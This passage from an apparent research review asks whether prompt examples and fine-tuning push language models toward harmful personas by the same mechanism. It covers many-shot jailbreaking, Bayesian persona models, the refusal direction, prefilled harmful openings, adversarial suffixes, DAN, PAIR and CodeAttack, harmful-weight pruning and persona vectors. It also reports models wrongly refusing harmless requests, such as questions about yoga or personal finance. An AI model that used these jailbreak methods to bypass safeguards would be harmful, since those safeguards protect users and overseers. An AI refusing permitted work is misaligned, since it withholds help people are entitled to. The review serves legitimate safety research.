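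Models can also learn one feature of the examples and not another. Dai and Patel began every example answer with the same short label. Llama-3.1-8B copied the label in 86.9% of its refusals, so it had learned the format without the compliance. When they replaced the label with a cheerful opening phrase, Gemma-4-31B used the phrase in 52.1% of its compliant answers and 0.1% of its refusals. Gemma may have learned the format but dropped it when refusing. A single measure of how much the examples changed a model would not capture this difference.

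### The missing experiment

To test Chen and colleagues' claim directly, researchers could fine-tune a copy of the model on the harmful examples used in the prompt, then measure how prompting and fine-tuning each shift the activations for the request from those of the original model without the examples. If the claim is right, the two shifts should point in similar directions and grow in size at similar rates as examples are added. They would have to fix the training settings in advance. Repeating the comparison with harmless examples of equal length would show how much of the agreement comes from harmfulness, and repeating it on a model with random weights would reveal the kind of false agreement that Deutch and colleagues found in earlier comparisons.

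By December 2026, nobody appeared to have published this comparison for harmful examples. Dherin and colleagues made a similar comparison, but for a small transformer trained on linear regression. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) covers the fine-tuning half by measuring how fine-tuning shifts the activations at the last token of each query. It finds that the shifts for training queries resemble those for the queries that later bring out misalignment. Chen and colleagues measured the prompting half, but on a two-dimensional map that discards most of the information about direction.

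That information matters because methods with the same purpose can move a model in unrelated directions. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* compared three ways of adapting a prompt to a task. In one of the model's later layers, the average cosine between the shifts they produced was 0.33 for the most similar pair and 0.01, almost a right angle, for the least similar.

*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* comes closest to a side-by-side test of prompting and fine-tuning. In each run, it gave a model four question-answer pairs in the prompt and separately trained a LoRA on 160 answers, across 18 models and three groups of behaviours. The prompt improved scores by 0.30 on the group called traits, 0.60 on transformations and 0.02 on maps. The LoRA improved them by 0.57, 0.94 and 0.87. The LoRA's larger gains could be due to its having far more data, but the prompt achieved nearly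 two-thirds of the LoRA's gain on transformations and almost none of it on maps, so no single conversion rate between prompt examples and training examples would fit all three groups.

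## Prompts and training as evidence about a hidden persona or task

The main rival to the gradient-descent account is that a model uses the examples in a prompt as evidence about what kind of text it is reading, rather than training on them. On this account, a model that reads a hundred leaked recipes infers that the text is a conversation with an indiscreet assistant and continues it accordingly. Training determines how probable the model considers each kind of text before it reads the prompt. If prompts and fine-tuning both shift the same estimate of what kind of text the model is reading, the hidden-variable claim is true.

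### Recognising a familiar pattern

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) traces in-context learning to the structure of pretraining text. A short biography usually gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, so a model predicts the text better if it infers that the document is a biography. Xie and colleagues call the pattern behind a document its concept. When a prompt lists "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and ends with "Marie Curie was", GPT-3's most probable continuation is "Polish". The examples indicate which concept from pretraining applies, without adding any information about Curie.

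The prediction is an average over concepts, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

As examples accumulate, the weight should concentrate on the concept they share. But prompts differ from ordinary documents because they jump abruptly between examples, and no biography would go from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the weight still concentrates on the right concept if each example provides more information about it than the jumps between examples obscure. Longer examples therefore help, because they contain more normal text for every jump.

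To test this, they built an artificial language called GINC from five concepts. Each concept was a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between unseen states and produces tokens. Small transformers trained on GINC learned from prompts, and did better with more examples and with longer examples. They didn't learn from prompts if their training text came from only one concept, or if the prompts came from concepts missing from the training text. LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, did better than the transformers, scoring 95.8% in one version of the test, compared with 84.7% for the largest transformer. This kind of in-context learning therefore doesn't require attention, which the regression constructions depend on.

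Ghosh and colleagues found that language models can learn invented grammars from prompts, so the failure on new concepts is a problem for the theory. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might handle some new concepts by combining familiar parts, such as known meanings with known syntax.

### Adding up the evidence

Bayes' rule is simplest when there are only two possibilities. Suppose the restaurant's assistant is either discreet or indiscreet:

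log [P(indiscreet | examples) / P(discreet | examples)] = log [P(indiscreet) / P(discreet)] + Σ log [P(example | indiscreet) / P(example | discreet)]

The first term on the right is the prior log-odds, and the sum is the evidence. The formula assumes the examples are independent once the persona is fixed.

In each example, the assistant gives out a recipe. An indiscreet assistant does this with probability 0.9, and a discreet one with probability 0.5, because many of the recipes aren't secret. Each example therefore multiplies the odds of indiscretion by 1.8, which adds about 0.59 to the log-odds. A prior of one in a thousand corresponds to log-odds of −6.9, so about 12 examples raise the probability of indiscretion to about one half. With a prior of one in a million, or log-odds of −13.8, it takes about 24.

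| Examples | Prior of 1 in 1,000 | Prior of 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 6 | 3.3% | 0.003% |
| 12 | 53.7% | 0.1% |
| 18 | 97.5% | 3.8% |
| 24 | 99.9% | 57.2% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 97.9% |

Both columns follow the same S-shaped curve, but the one with the lower prior rises later. If safety training made the indiscreet persona a thousand times rarer, an attacker would need only twice as many examples.

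The model would need fewer examples if each were stronger evidence. If a discreet assistant gave such an answer only once in a hundred times, two examples would overcome the first prior and four the second. Openly harmful answers should be at least this strong as evidence, yet five had no effect on Claude 2.0 in Anil and colleagues' tests. A hundred would be necessary only if the prior were about one in 10¹⁹⁵. Real models evidently give each example far less weight than this formula does, so the theory needs a correction to fit them.

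### A law for the number of examples

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned Bayes' rule into a prediction about what a model will do after n examples. Let ρₘ be the prior probability of task m, and let pₘ be the probability of each example under that task. After n examples, the weight on task m is proportional to ρₘpₘⁿ. Averaging the probability of one more example over these weights gives:

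P(next example | n examples) = Σ ρₘpₘⁿ⁺¹ / Σ ρₘpₘⁿ

For the restaurant's assistant with a prior of one in a thousand, the probability of giving out the next recipe starts at 0.50, reaches 0.71 after 12 examples and levels off at 0.90. To fit real models, Arora and colleagues replaced n with Kn, where the fitted K measures how much evidence each example provides.

They tested the law on small GPT-2-style models trained on GINC. The five concepts were equally common in the training text, and the fitted priors were roughly equal, as expected. Longer examples gave a higher K. To imitate safety training, they then fine-tuned the models on text from one concept and used prompts to bring back the other four. Small amounts of fine-tuning changed the prior strongly but left the models' knowledge of the suppressed concepts mostly intact. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before the prior changed.

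Preference training had a different effect. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs and widens the gap between their probabilities. In the GINC models, it also lowered each concept's fitted probability of producing its own typical text, even for the concept it was supposed to favour. DPO is known to have this side effect, because the gap can widen while both outputs become less probable. All the laws that Arora and colleagues tried fitted worse as DPO continued. "Training sets the prior" therefore fairly summarises light fine-tuning by imitation, but not every kind of training.

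In the comparison most relevant to safety, Arora and colleagues gave the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B prompts filled with harmful exchanges or with answers typical of undesirable personalities. The instruction-trained model had a lower fitted prior for unsafe behaviour, but with enough examples, its probability for the unsafe task still rose almost to 1. Instruction training had made the behaviour less probable at the outset but no harder to bring back. Anil and colleagues had found much the same pattern in their power laws, where safety training raised the curves without flattening them. Arora and colleagues suggest that instruction training may be too small relative to pretraining to change a model's knowledge.

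This reading depends on the law being right, and curves with no Bayesian basis fit about as well. Across seven instruction-trained models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the average error, as a fraction of the average probability, was 0.163 for the Bayesian law, 0.160 for a logistic curve and 0.168 for a power law. Most of the differences weren't statistically significant. On GINC, the Bayesian law predicted the rest of a curve from the first 5% of its points more accurately, with an error of 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the power law and 0.081 for the logistic curve. Arora and colleagues conclude that their results are compatible with Bayesian learning but don't prove it.

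### Steering and the tipping point

Bigelow and colleagues predicted the combined effect of examples and steering with a formula of four fitted numbers:

log-odds of the persona = b + am + γN^(1−α)

Here b is the log-odds with no examples and no steering, m is the steering strength, and a is the effect of one unit of it. N is the number of examples, γ sets how much they count, and α makes later examples count for less. (This α is not the exponent in Anil and colleagues' power law.) The persona becomes more probable than not when the total reaches zero, so the tipping point is:

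N* = [−(b + am) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

With the invented values b = −6, a = 2, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, and no steering, the model tips after 36 examples. One unit of steering towards the persona lowers this to 16, and one unit away from it raises it to 64. Because later examples count for less, a low prior is also more protective. Doubling b from −6 to −12 raises the tipping point from 36 examples to 144. If every example counted in full, the tipping point would only double.

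Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave the model up to 128 examples and used yes-or-no questions about five personas, including psychopathy and narcissism. To get a steering vector, they subtracted the average activations on one set of prompts from the average on a contrasting set. They fitted the formula at some steering strengths and predicted the model's answers at others. The correlation was 0.98 between predicted and actual answers, and 0.97 between predicted and actual tipping points. The formula also worked on a task with no persona, in which the model had to learn swapped labels for the sentiment of financial news.

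The agreement has limits. Steering worked in only one or a few layers, and its effect tapered off at high strengths. It had no clear effect on some models, such as Phi-4-mini. The formula also describes averages over many prompts better than it describes individual answers.

Calling the steering term a change in the prior is an interpretation. In the experiment, steering adds about the same amount to the log-odds however many examples there are. But a sentence that appeared in every prompt and favoured the persona would also add a constant amount, and it would count as evidence. The experiment therefore supports the additive form more firmly than the division into prior and evidence.

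### Fine-tuning as another term in the sum

Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, proposed that fine-tuning belongs in the same sum:

log-odds of the persona = prior + shift from fine-tuning + shift from the prompt

The experiments used harmless facts about Adolf Hitler's life, such as his birthplace and daily habits, written as questions and first-person answers. No single fact identifies him. Earlier research had found that a model fine-tuned on such facts adopts his identity and answers unrelated questions in character, an effect known as weird generalisation.

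The same facts also induced the persona when given in a prompt. Llama 3.3 70B identified as Hitler half the time after about six facts, and the rate rose along the S-shaped curve that Bigelow and colleagues' formula predicts. Its average alignment score fell from about 92 out of 100 to about 53 on five unrelated questions, and from 91 to 74 on a broader set of 38. GPT-4.1 also took on the identity about 90% of the time, but its alignment score dropped only to between 70 and 80. The full paper, by Kim, Berczi and Ududec, extends the prompting results to nine personas and thirteen models, which all passed the halfway point after 3 to 10 facts. Harmless personas caused almost no misalignment, so the misalignment came from the character rather than from adopting a persona.

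To test whether the terms add, Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the facts, then filled its prompt with contrary evidence in the form of answers where the assistant describes itself as an AI. After two passes over the training data, the model identified as Hitler 71% of the time, and the contrary evidence recovered 68% of the lost alignment. After five passes, the model identified as Hitler 99% of the time, and the contrary evidence recovered only 14%. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the prior had become too concentrated for the prompt to shift.

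The sum predicts most of this decline without any such hardening. Rates of 71% and 99% correspond to log-odds of 0.9 and 4.6. If contrary evidence subtracts 2.1 from each, the first rate falls to 23%, a 68% reduction, while the second falls only to 92%, a 7% reduction. The comparison is rough because the reported recovery is in alignment, not identity, but the measured recovery of 14% is, if anything, larger than the sum predicts.

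Other results fit the formula less well. In the models trained for one or two passes, the first four to eight contrary answers made the persona more common, although each should have made it less common. Berczi and colleagues think the question-and-answer format initially evoked the persona because it resembled the fine-tuning data. This is plausible, but it would mean that an example's format and content can have opposite effects, and the formula has only one term for both.

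Formatting tags further complicate how evidence from prompts and training adds up. Berczi and colleagues fine-tuned a model to adopt the persona only when the text carried certain tags. When the prompt contained tagged evidence against the persona, the rate at which the model adopted it on tagged questions fell from 60% to zero. When that evidence was untagged, the rate rose to 72%. They propose that the model keeps separate estimates for tagged and untagged text. But if the estimates were fully separate, untagged evidence would leave the rate at 60%, so the rise needs a further explanation unless it is partly chance. With about 100 answers per condition, a 12-point difference is near the edge of what chance could produce.

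Lists of German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names change a model's persona in fine-tuning, but they had essentially no effect in prompts, even with 90 examples. Berczi and colleagues say this is because such lists don't point to a coherent character in the pretraining text. But prompting and fine-tuning start from the same prior, so a weak prior should hinder both. If the theory is right to add prior and evidence, the same lists must provide much stronger evidence in fine-tuning than in a prompt, and the theory doesn't explain why.

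*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), by Sturgeon, Africa and Black, reports a similar gap. Across 15 historical figures, Llama 3.3 70B took on the figure's identity 98.4% of the time after fine-tuning but 50.4% of the time with 32 facts in its prompt. The prompts worked 80% to 100% of the time for more famous figures and not at all for some obscure ones. Differing priors would produce this pattern, but fine-tuning overcame nearly all of the differences.

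### One persona or several

If a single estimate controlled the persona, two versions of a model equally confident of being Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, should behave alike. In a follow-up, *Personascope* (2026), Berczi and colleagues made GPT-4.1 into Voldemort through examples in the prompt, a short instruction or fine-tuning. All the versions introduced themselves as Voldemort, but when asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version with examples in its prompt refused, while the others gave ruthless advice.

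The type of prompt mattered, as well as whether the model was prompted or fine-tuned. The two-sentence instruction produced at least as strong an identity as ordinary fine-tuning and also changed the model's answers to questions about values, though fine-tuned models still scored higher on a few measures of harmful behaviour. Examples in the prompt barely changed any of these measures.

A defender of the theory could also propose that the examples may raise the probability of "an assistant playing Voldemort", while fine-tuning may raise the probability of "Voldemort" himself. This fits a comment by one of the researchers on the earlier post, which described personas induced by examples as "largely role-play". The refinement is reasonable, but a theory that can add a persona to explain each new difference predicts very little. Its defenders need a way to tell the two personas apart before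 seeing how the model behaves.

A single persona estimate also can't explain some results from fine-tuning alone. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compares how often fine-tuned models show an unsafe persona inside and outside the subject area of their training data. After a transformation that stretches differences near 0% and 100%, much as log-odds do, the two rates often lie on a straight line. A single estimate would explain the line, but not why its slope depends on which layers the fine-tuning changed. The slope is steeper when the changes are in earlier layers, so models with the same rate of unsafe answers inside the training area can have different rates outside it.

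### Whether models obey Bayes' rule

Exact Bayesian learning has a consequence that researchers can check without knowing the prior. Suppose a coin has come up heads 6 times in 10 flips, and every possible bias was equally probable beforehand. A Bayesian then gives heads a probability of 7/12. After one imagined flip, this becomes 8/13 if the flip is heads and 7/13 if it is tails. The average of these, weighted by how probable each flip is, equals the original figure:

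(7/12 × 8/13) + (5/12 × 7/13) = 7/12

Imagined data contains no new information, so it can't change a Bayesian's prediction on average. This martingale property must hold for any Bayesian who thinks the order of the observations doesn't matter.

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested the Bayesian account on models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave each model a list of random outcomes, let it generate more, and measured whether its predictions drifted. With 50 coin flips in the prompt and 25 generated, most models stayed within the expected range, though GPT-4 often didn't. With 100 generated, models left that range more often. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, even over a fairly short run. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on invented patient records written in words.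 Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian.

Part of the drift could be accumulated error. Falck and colleagues note that even a small chance of departing from Bayesian learning at each step makes a departure likely at some point in a long run. A 1% chance per step becomes 63% over 100 steps. They relied mainly on short runs for this reason, so accumulated error does little to explain the bell-curve result. The result is still limited, because the models are several generations old and the tasks were deliberately simple. The test also rules out exact Bayesian learning, whereas Bigelow and colleagues' formula only has to be a good approximation. Their formula already departs from Bayes' rule for independent examples, since it gives later examples less weight.

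The order of examples is a more practical problem for the log-odds account. Adding up independent evidence gives the same total in any order, but reordering the same four examples changed the accuracy of Xie and colleagues' GINC models by 10 to 40 percentage points. Order also matters in the defence against many-shot jailbreaking. The log-odds account explains better than gradient descent why a single refusal can outweigh many harmful examples, because a persona that always complies would almost never refuse. But under that account the refusal should work equally well anywhere in the prompt, and in Chen and colleagues' tests it worked well only at the end. A model might sensibly give more weight to recent text, since conversations change direction, but the log-odds sum has no term for this.

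Models can also give the prior too little weight, as a newer test shows. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) follows models through simulated series of experiments and estimates their beliefs from their written reasoning and their choices. The first batch of results seemed to replace most of the models' initial beliefs, while later updates were better calibrated. In the log-odds formula, by contrast, evidence can outweigh the prior but never erase it. However, choosing chemical reactions is very different from adopting a persona, and a model may treat the two differently.

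### Whether anything in the model computes the sum

An S-shaped curve could come from an estimate of the persona or from induction heads copying earlier parts of the prompt, so a good fit doesn't show which one produced the curve.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, tried to separate these explanations in Llama-3.1-8B. They arranged 16 words in a grid or a ring and gave the model long random walks in which each step went from a word to one of its neighbours. The model gradually learned which words could follow which. Other researchers had disagreed about whether it did this by inferring the whole layout or only by copying steps it had seen.

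When walks from both maps were mixed in one prompt, the model's activations contained both layouts, in separate sets of directions. Kowalyshyn and colleagues then inserted activations from a prompt based on one map while the model was reading a prompt based on the other. In the late layers, this made steps that belonged to the first map more likely even if they had never appeared in the prompt, which copying from the prompt can't explain. Adding the average difference between the two maps to the activations recovered about 45% of the effect of changing the prompt, while random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. Steps missing from the prompt were harder to shift than steps that had appeared in it, which suggests that copying also matters. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model uses both copying and a representation of the map.

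Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, looked for the probabilities themselves. They trained small transformers on sequences of rolls, each from one of several loaded dice, and found that the activations h in the middle of the network had a simple form:

h ≈ average + Σ βₖθₖ + current token

Each θₖ is a fixed direction for one of the dice, and the weights βₖ are positive and add up to one. As the model read more rolls, the weights closely followed the probabilities that Bayes' rule assigns to the dice. For dice that weren't in its training data, a model trained on enough different dice recorded how often each number had come up, using other directions nearly at right angles to the θₖ. So the same network can both recognise a familiar source and learn a new one, which Xie and colleagues' theory doesn't allow for.

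Yan and colleagues also applied this analysis to an instruction-trained language model, using the personas that Bigelow and colleagues had studied. The weight on a persona rose like a probability as evidence for that persona accumulated in the prompt. This is the most direct sign so far that a language model represents the estimate the theory requires, although the weight could track the evidence without controlling the model's answers. The model's parameters stayed fixed throughout. If fine-tuning shifts the same estimate, it should raise the weight on the persona before the prompt contains any examples.

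## Whether prompts and weight changes act on the same internal features

Researchers can look for a shared variable or a shared weak point by measuring a model's activations while a prompt or a weight change makes it misbehave. Most of this work is about refusals, which are easy to recognise and seem to depend on a fairly simple internal signal.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found this signal by comparing averages. They ran each model on 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones and recorded the activations between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. If μ is the average activation for the harmful instructions and ν the average for the harmless ones, the refusal direction is:

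r = μ − ν

Suppose an activation had only two numbers and the averages were (4, 3) and (1, −1). Then r would be (3, 4), which has length 5. The strength of the signal in a new activation x is its component along r:

component = (x · r) / ‖r‖

For x = (5, 5), this is 35/5 = 7, well above the average of 4.8 for harmful instructions. Each layer and position gives its own candidate for r, and Arditi and colleagues kept the one that controlled refusals best with the least effect on other behaviour.

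They tested the direction in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. When they removed the component along r from the activations, the models answered harmful requests that they had previously refused. When they added r, the models refused harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues also proved that a certain weight change has exactly the same effect as removing the component from the activations, so a weight change can act on the refusal signal. But they calculated this change from the direction itself, whereas harmful fine-tuning follows the gradient of a loss. The proof therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning also acts on the signal.

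Some refusals evidently don't depend on this one direction. After the weight change removed it, Llama-2 7B answered 79.9% of a set of harmful requests when it had no system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), but only 22.6% with its default system prompt. The Qwen models showed no such gap. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites later work by Wollschläger and colleagues that found families of directions that can control refusal.

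### What jailbreaks do to the signal

Some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal. Arditi and colleagues found that adversarial suffixes, which are computer-optimised strings of text that an attacker adds to a request, stopped the signal from spreading to later positions in the prompt. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, also found that activations pointed less along the refusal direction when a prompt contained a jailbreak. They then trained models to refuse even when the direction was missing from some layers and positions, and the success rate of six kinds of attack fell by about 95%. This suggests that the attacks had relied on weakening the direction, but the training also included replies that began harmfully and then turned into refusals, which may explain part of the improvement.

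A successful jailbreak doesn't always weaken the refusal signal. *JailbreakLens* (2024) separately measured the output of components that favour refusal and components that favour agreement. An automated attack called GPTFuzz reduced the refusal signal from 1.0 to 0.28 and barely changed the agreement signal. Adversarial suffixes didn't reduce the refusal signal but raised the agreement signal from −0.02 to 0.98. The suffix result differs from what Arditi and colleagues found, perhaps because the two studies measured refusal differently.

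There is less evidence on whether harmful fine-tuning weakens the same signal. Xie and colleagues excluded fine-tuning attacks from their study. The main argument connecting prompts and fine-tuning is based on the wording of the models' replies.

### A safeguard a few tokens deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, a weakness that could explain both prompting and fine-tuning failures. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when the researchers made its replies begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". Pretraining had already taught the model that text starting with a refusal rarely goes on to comply, so safety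 training can succeed by changing only the opening.

To find out whether it does, they took harmful answers and compared the predictions of the safety-trained and base models at each token. They measured the difference with the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ p log(p/q)

Here p is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to each possible next token, and q is the probability that the base model gives to it. If there are only two possible tokens and safety training raises the probability of one from 0.1 to 0.9, the divergence is 1.76. If it doesn't change the probabilities, the divergence is zero. In both the Llama and Gemma models, the divergence was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones.

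Common training methods explain this pattern. People who write example refusals don't write half of a harmful answer before refusing. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies, and once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening to penalise.

A prompt can exploit this by changing how the reply begins. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%. Once the restaurant's assistant has started a reply with "The sauce begins with", its safety training has little influence on the next word. Attackers usually optimise adversarial suffixes to make the model begin by agreeing. Many-shot jailbreaking may work similarly, since every example in the prompt shows a reply that begins by complying.

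Fine-tuning also has its largest effect on the opening. When the team trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the loss was highest on the first few tokens because the model had learned to give compliant openings a very low probability. The gradient was also largest there, so those predictions changed most. The rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

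If prompts and fine-tuning exploit the same weak point, one repair should help against both. Qi and colleagues designed a separate remedy for each. To counter attacks on the opening of a reply, they trained models on replies that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. To counter fine-tuning, they used a loss that discourages large changes to the first few tokens. Both remedies helped, which supports the idea that these tokens matter in both cases. But the second remedy works only if whoever fine-tunes the model uses it, so it doesn't repair the model itself.

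Safety training can go deeper than this. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a staged version of preference training. Averaged across three models, it suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply 2.7 times as strongly as the standard version. Models trained this way also resisted better when an attacker supplied a harmful opening.

### Recognising harm without refusing

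A model that answers a harmful request may have failed to recognise the harm, or it may have recognised it and answered anyway. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence of separate signals for recognising harm and for refusing. Activations at the last token of the user's instruction clustered by whether the instruction was harmful, while those at the end of the full prompt, after the formatting tokens that precede the reply, clustered by whether the model would refuse.

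To check that these signals do different things, Zhao and colleagues gave models a harmless instruction followed by a question about whether it could cause harm. The models normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". A reader of their summary pointed out that if the refusal direction just makes negative words more likely, it would produce "No" whether or not the model represented the instruction as harmful. Zhao and colleagues agreed that the direction may mainly produce refusal words. The test is therefore better evidence that the harmfulness direction changes the model's representation of harm than that the refusal direction leaves it unchanged.

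Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreaks generally lowered the refusal signal, but some left the harmfulness signal high. They also found that harmful fine-tuning had little effect on the harmfulness signal, even though the models now accepted harmful instructions. So a prompt and a weight change can both stop a model from refusing while leaving its harmfulness signal largely intact.

A detector based on the harmfulness signal caught 75% of harmful requests disguised by persuasion techniques in tests with a Qwen2 model, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model built to detect unsafe content. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a similar signal becomes clearer as a harmful reply gets longer. The researchers could read this signal much more easily from inserted copies of the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn than from the reply's own tokens.

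But jailbreaks don't all leave the model in this state. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both signals in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B during three kinds of successful attack, and found that each kind produced a different combination of the two signals before the reply began.

| Attack | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| DAN, which assigns the model a persona | Active | Suppressed |
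| PAIR, which rewords the request repeatedly | Suppressed | Active |
| CodeAttack, which hides the request in computer code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

PAIR is the most surprising case because it succeeded while the refusal signal was active. This doesn't fit the paper's statement that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction. An earlier study, *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), found similar variation. One role-play jailbreak succeeded 96.88% of the time on Qwen 14B even though it seemed to reduce the harmfulness signal less than other jailbreaks.

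Harmful fine-tuning, as Zhao and colleagues describe it, looks more like the DAN attack than like PAIR or CodeAttack. Those two work at least partly by preventing the model from recognising the request as harmful, which fine-tuning doesn't seem to do. The comparison is tentative because it combines results from different studies, and Chua and colleagues tested only prompts.

The three attacks differ less once the model starts to reply. As it wrote harmful answers under DAN and PAIR, its activations came to resemble those of ordinary harmful text, and the harmfulness and refusal signals returned. The effect was weaker under CodeAttack. Chua and colleagues used this finding to train models in which the two signals rise together, before and during the reply. The average success rate of four attacks fell to about a fifth of its original level. The same training can therefore stop prompts that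 initially suppress different signals, which supports the weak-point claim for jailbreaks but doesn't test it for fine-tuning.

### The weights that produce harmful answers

A refusal mechanism affects whether a model complies, but the model must also be able to write the harmful answer. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for weights that are specifically needed for this. They gave each weight w a score:

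score = w × ∂L/∂w

L is the loss on a harmful answer, and ∂L/∂w is the rate at which this loss changes with the weight. The score estimates how much the loss would fall if the weight were set to zero. For a weight of 0.5 and a rate of −0.2, the score is −0.1, so setting the weight to zero would raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer less likely. Orgad and colleagues averaged the scores over 412 harmful answers, then set the weights with the most negative scores to zero, sparing any that were also important for ordinary instructions. This procedure, called pruning, removed between 0.0005% and 0.001% of the weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

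They tested the pruned models on failures caused by prompts and failures caused by weight changes. An automated grader gave each answer a harmfulness score from 0 to 1, based on how readily the model complied and how specific the answer was. The table shows scores before and after pruning. For fine-tuning on harmless data, it compares models pruned beforehand with unpruned models.

| Cause of failure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
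|---|---|---|---|
| Translated request with a role-play instruction | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| 256 harmful examples in the prompt | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |

Pruning the same number of random weights of similar size had almost no effect. Pruning weights chosen using only one kind of harm, such as malware, also reduced harmful answers of other kinds, such as hate speech. The same method couldn't remove factual knowledge without also damaging other abilities, so the result isn't just a property of pruning.

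Part of the improvement came from extra caution. After pruning, Llama refused 70.1% of harmless questions about personal finance, up from 2.3%. Orgad and colleagues therefore disabled refusals and supplied the opening of a harmful answer. Pruning still lowered Llama's score from 0.67 to 0.35 under these conditions. This shows that the pruned weights do more than hold back refusals, but Llama retains a substantial part of its ability to write harmful answers after they are removed.

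The weights that produce harmful answers become easier to separate from those the model needs for other tasks during safety training. Orgad and colleagues pruned successive versions of OLMo 3, again with refusals disabled and the same limit on lost accuracy. Pruning reduced harmful answers by 38.5% in the version trained to imitate example answers, and by 94.1% in the version that had also been trained on pairs of better and worse answers. Safety training therefore seems to change more than the first few tokens of an answer, at least in some models, and it may partly create the mechanism that the failures share.

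Fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples partly restored the pruned models' ability to give harmful answers. They quickly learned to comply again, but their answers often had the right format and little content. The automated grader's scores overstated this recovery. Another language model rated how useful the answers would be to a malicious user on a scale from 1 to 10. After fine-tuning, the median for unpruned models was 9, while the pruned models gave many more answers that scored between 1 and 4. When asked to design a tool for producing fake reviews, an unpruned Llama wrote a detailed specification, and the pruned one wrote a single sentence describing the tool. The automated grader gave them 0.95 and 0.81.

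Examples in the prompt had a similar effect on the pruned Llama model. Its harmfulness score rose from 0.004 with four examples to 0.245 with 16, slightly above the unpruned model's 0.218. But the two pruned Qwen models' scores stayed below 0.05 with up to 256 examples in the prompt, even though fine-tuning on 30 examples partly restored their harmful answers. This isn't a direct comparison, because the tests used different sets of requests and the fine-tuning examples differed from those in the prompts. Still, if reading an example had the same effect as training on it, hundreds of examples in a prompt should have restored at least some of the harmful answers.

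Orgad and colleagues also fine-tuned pruned models on narrow sets of bad advice to see whether they would still become misaligned. Pruning the weights for harmful answers reduced emergent misalignment only occasionally. Pruning a different small set of weights, chosen from models that were already misaligned, reduced it much more. Even if jailbreaks and harmful fine-tuning depend on the same weights, emergent misalignment seems to depend largely on others.

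### Persona vectors

A persona should affect more than refusals, since a malicious character would also give bad answers to innocent questions. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as malice or flattery. Like the refusal direction, a persona vector is a difference between average activations, in this case between replies that show the trait and replies that don't. Movement along these vectors tracks changes in character, whether caused by prompts or by fine-tuning. In the same year, researchers at OpenAI linked emergent misalignment to "persona features", which are also patterns in a model's activations.

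Su and colleagues used persona vectors to argue that character is a common cause of emergent misalignment, jailbreaks and backdoors, which are behaviours that training ties to a trigger such as a rare word. They fine-tuned models on answers to everyday questions, for example about health, written in an evil, flattering or fabricating character. The evil answers produced much more misalignment than merely wrong answers, which had almost no effect. But Orgad and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which models became misaligned after training on bad medical, financial or sports advice. The disagreement may be partly about definitions, because Su and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed clear malice or promoted illegal or plainly unethical acts.

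Examples that pushed activations further along the evil vector also led to more evil behaviour after fine-tuning, as the hidden-variable claim predicts for training.

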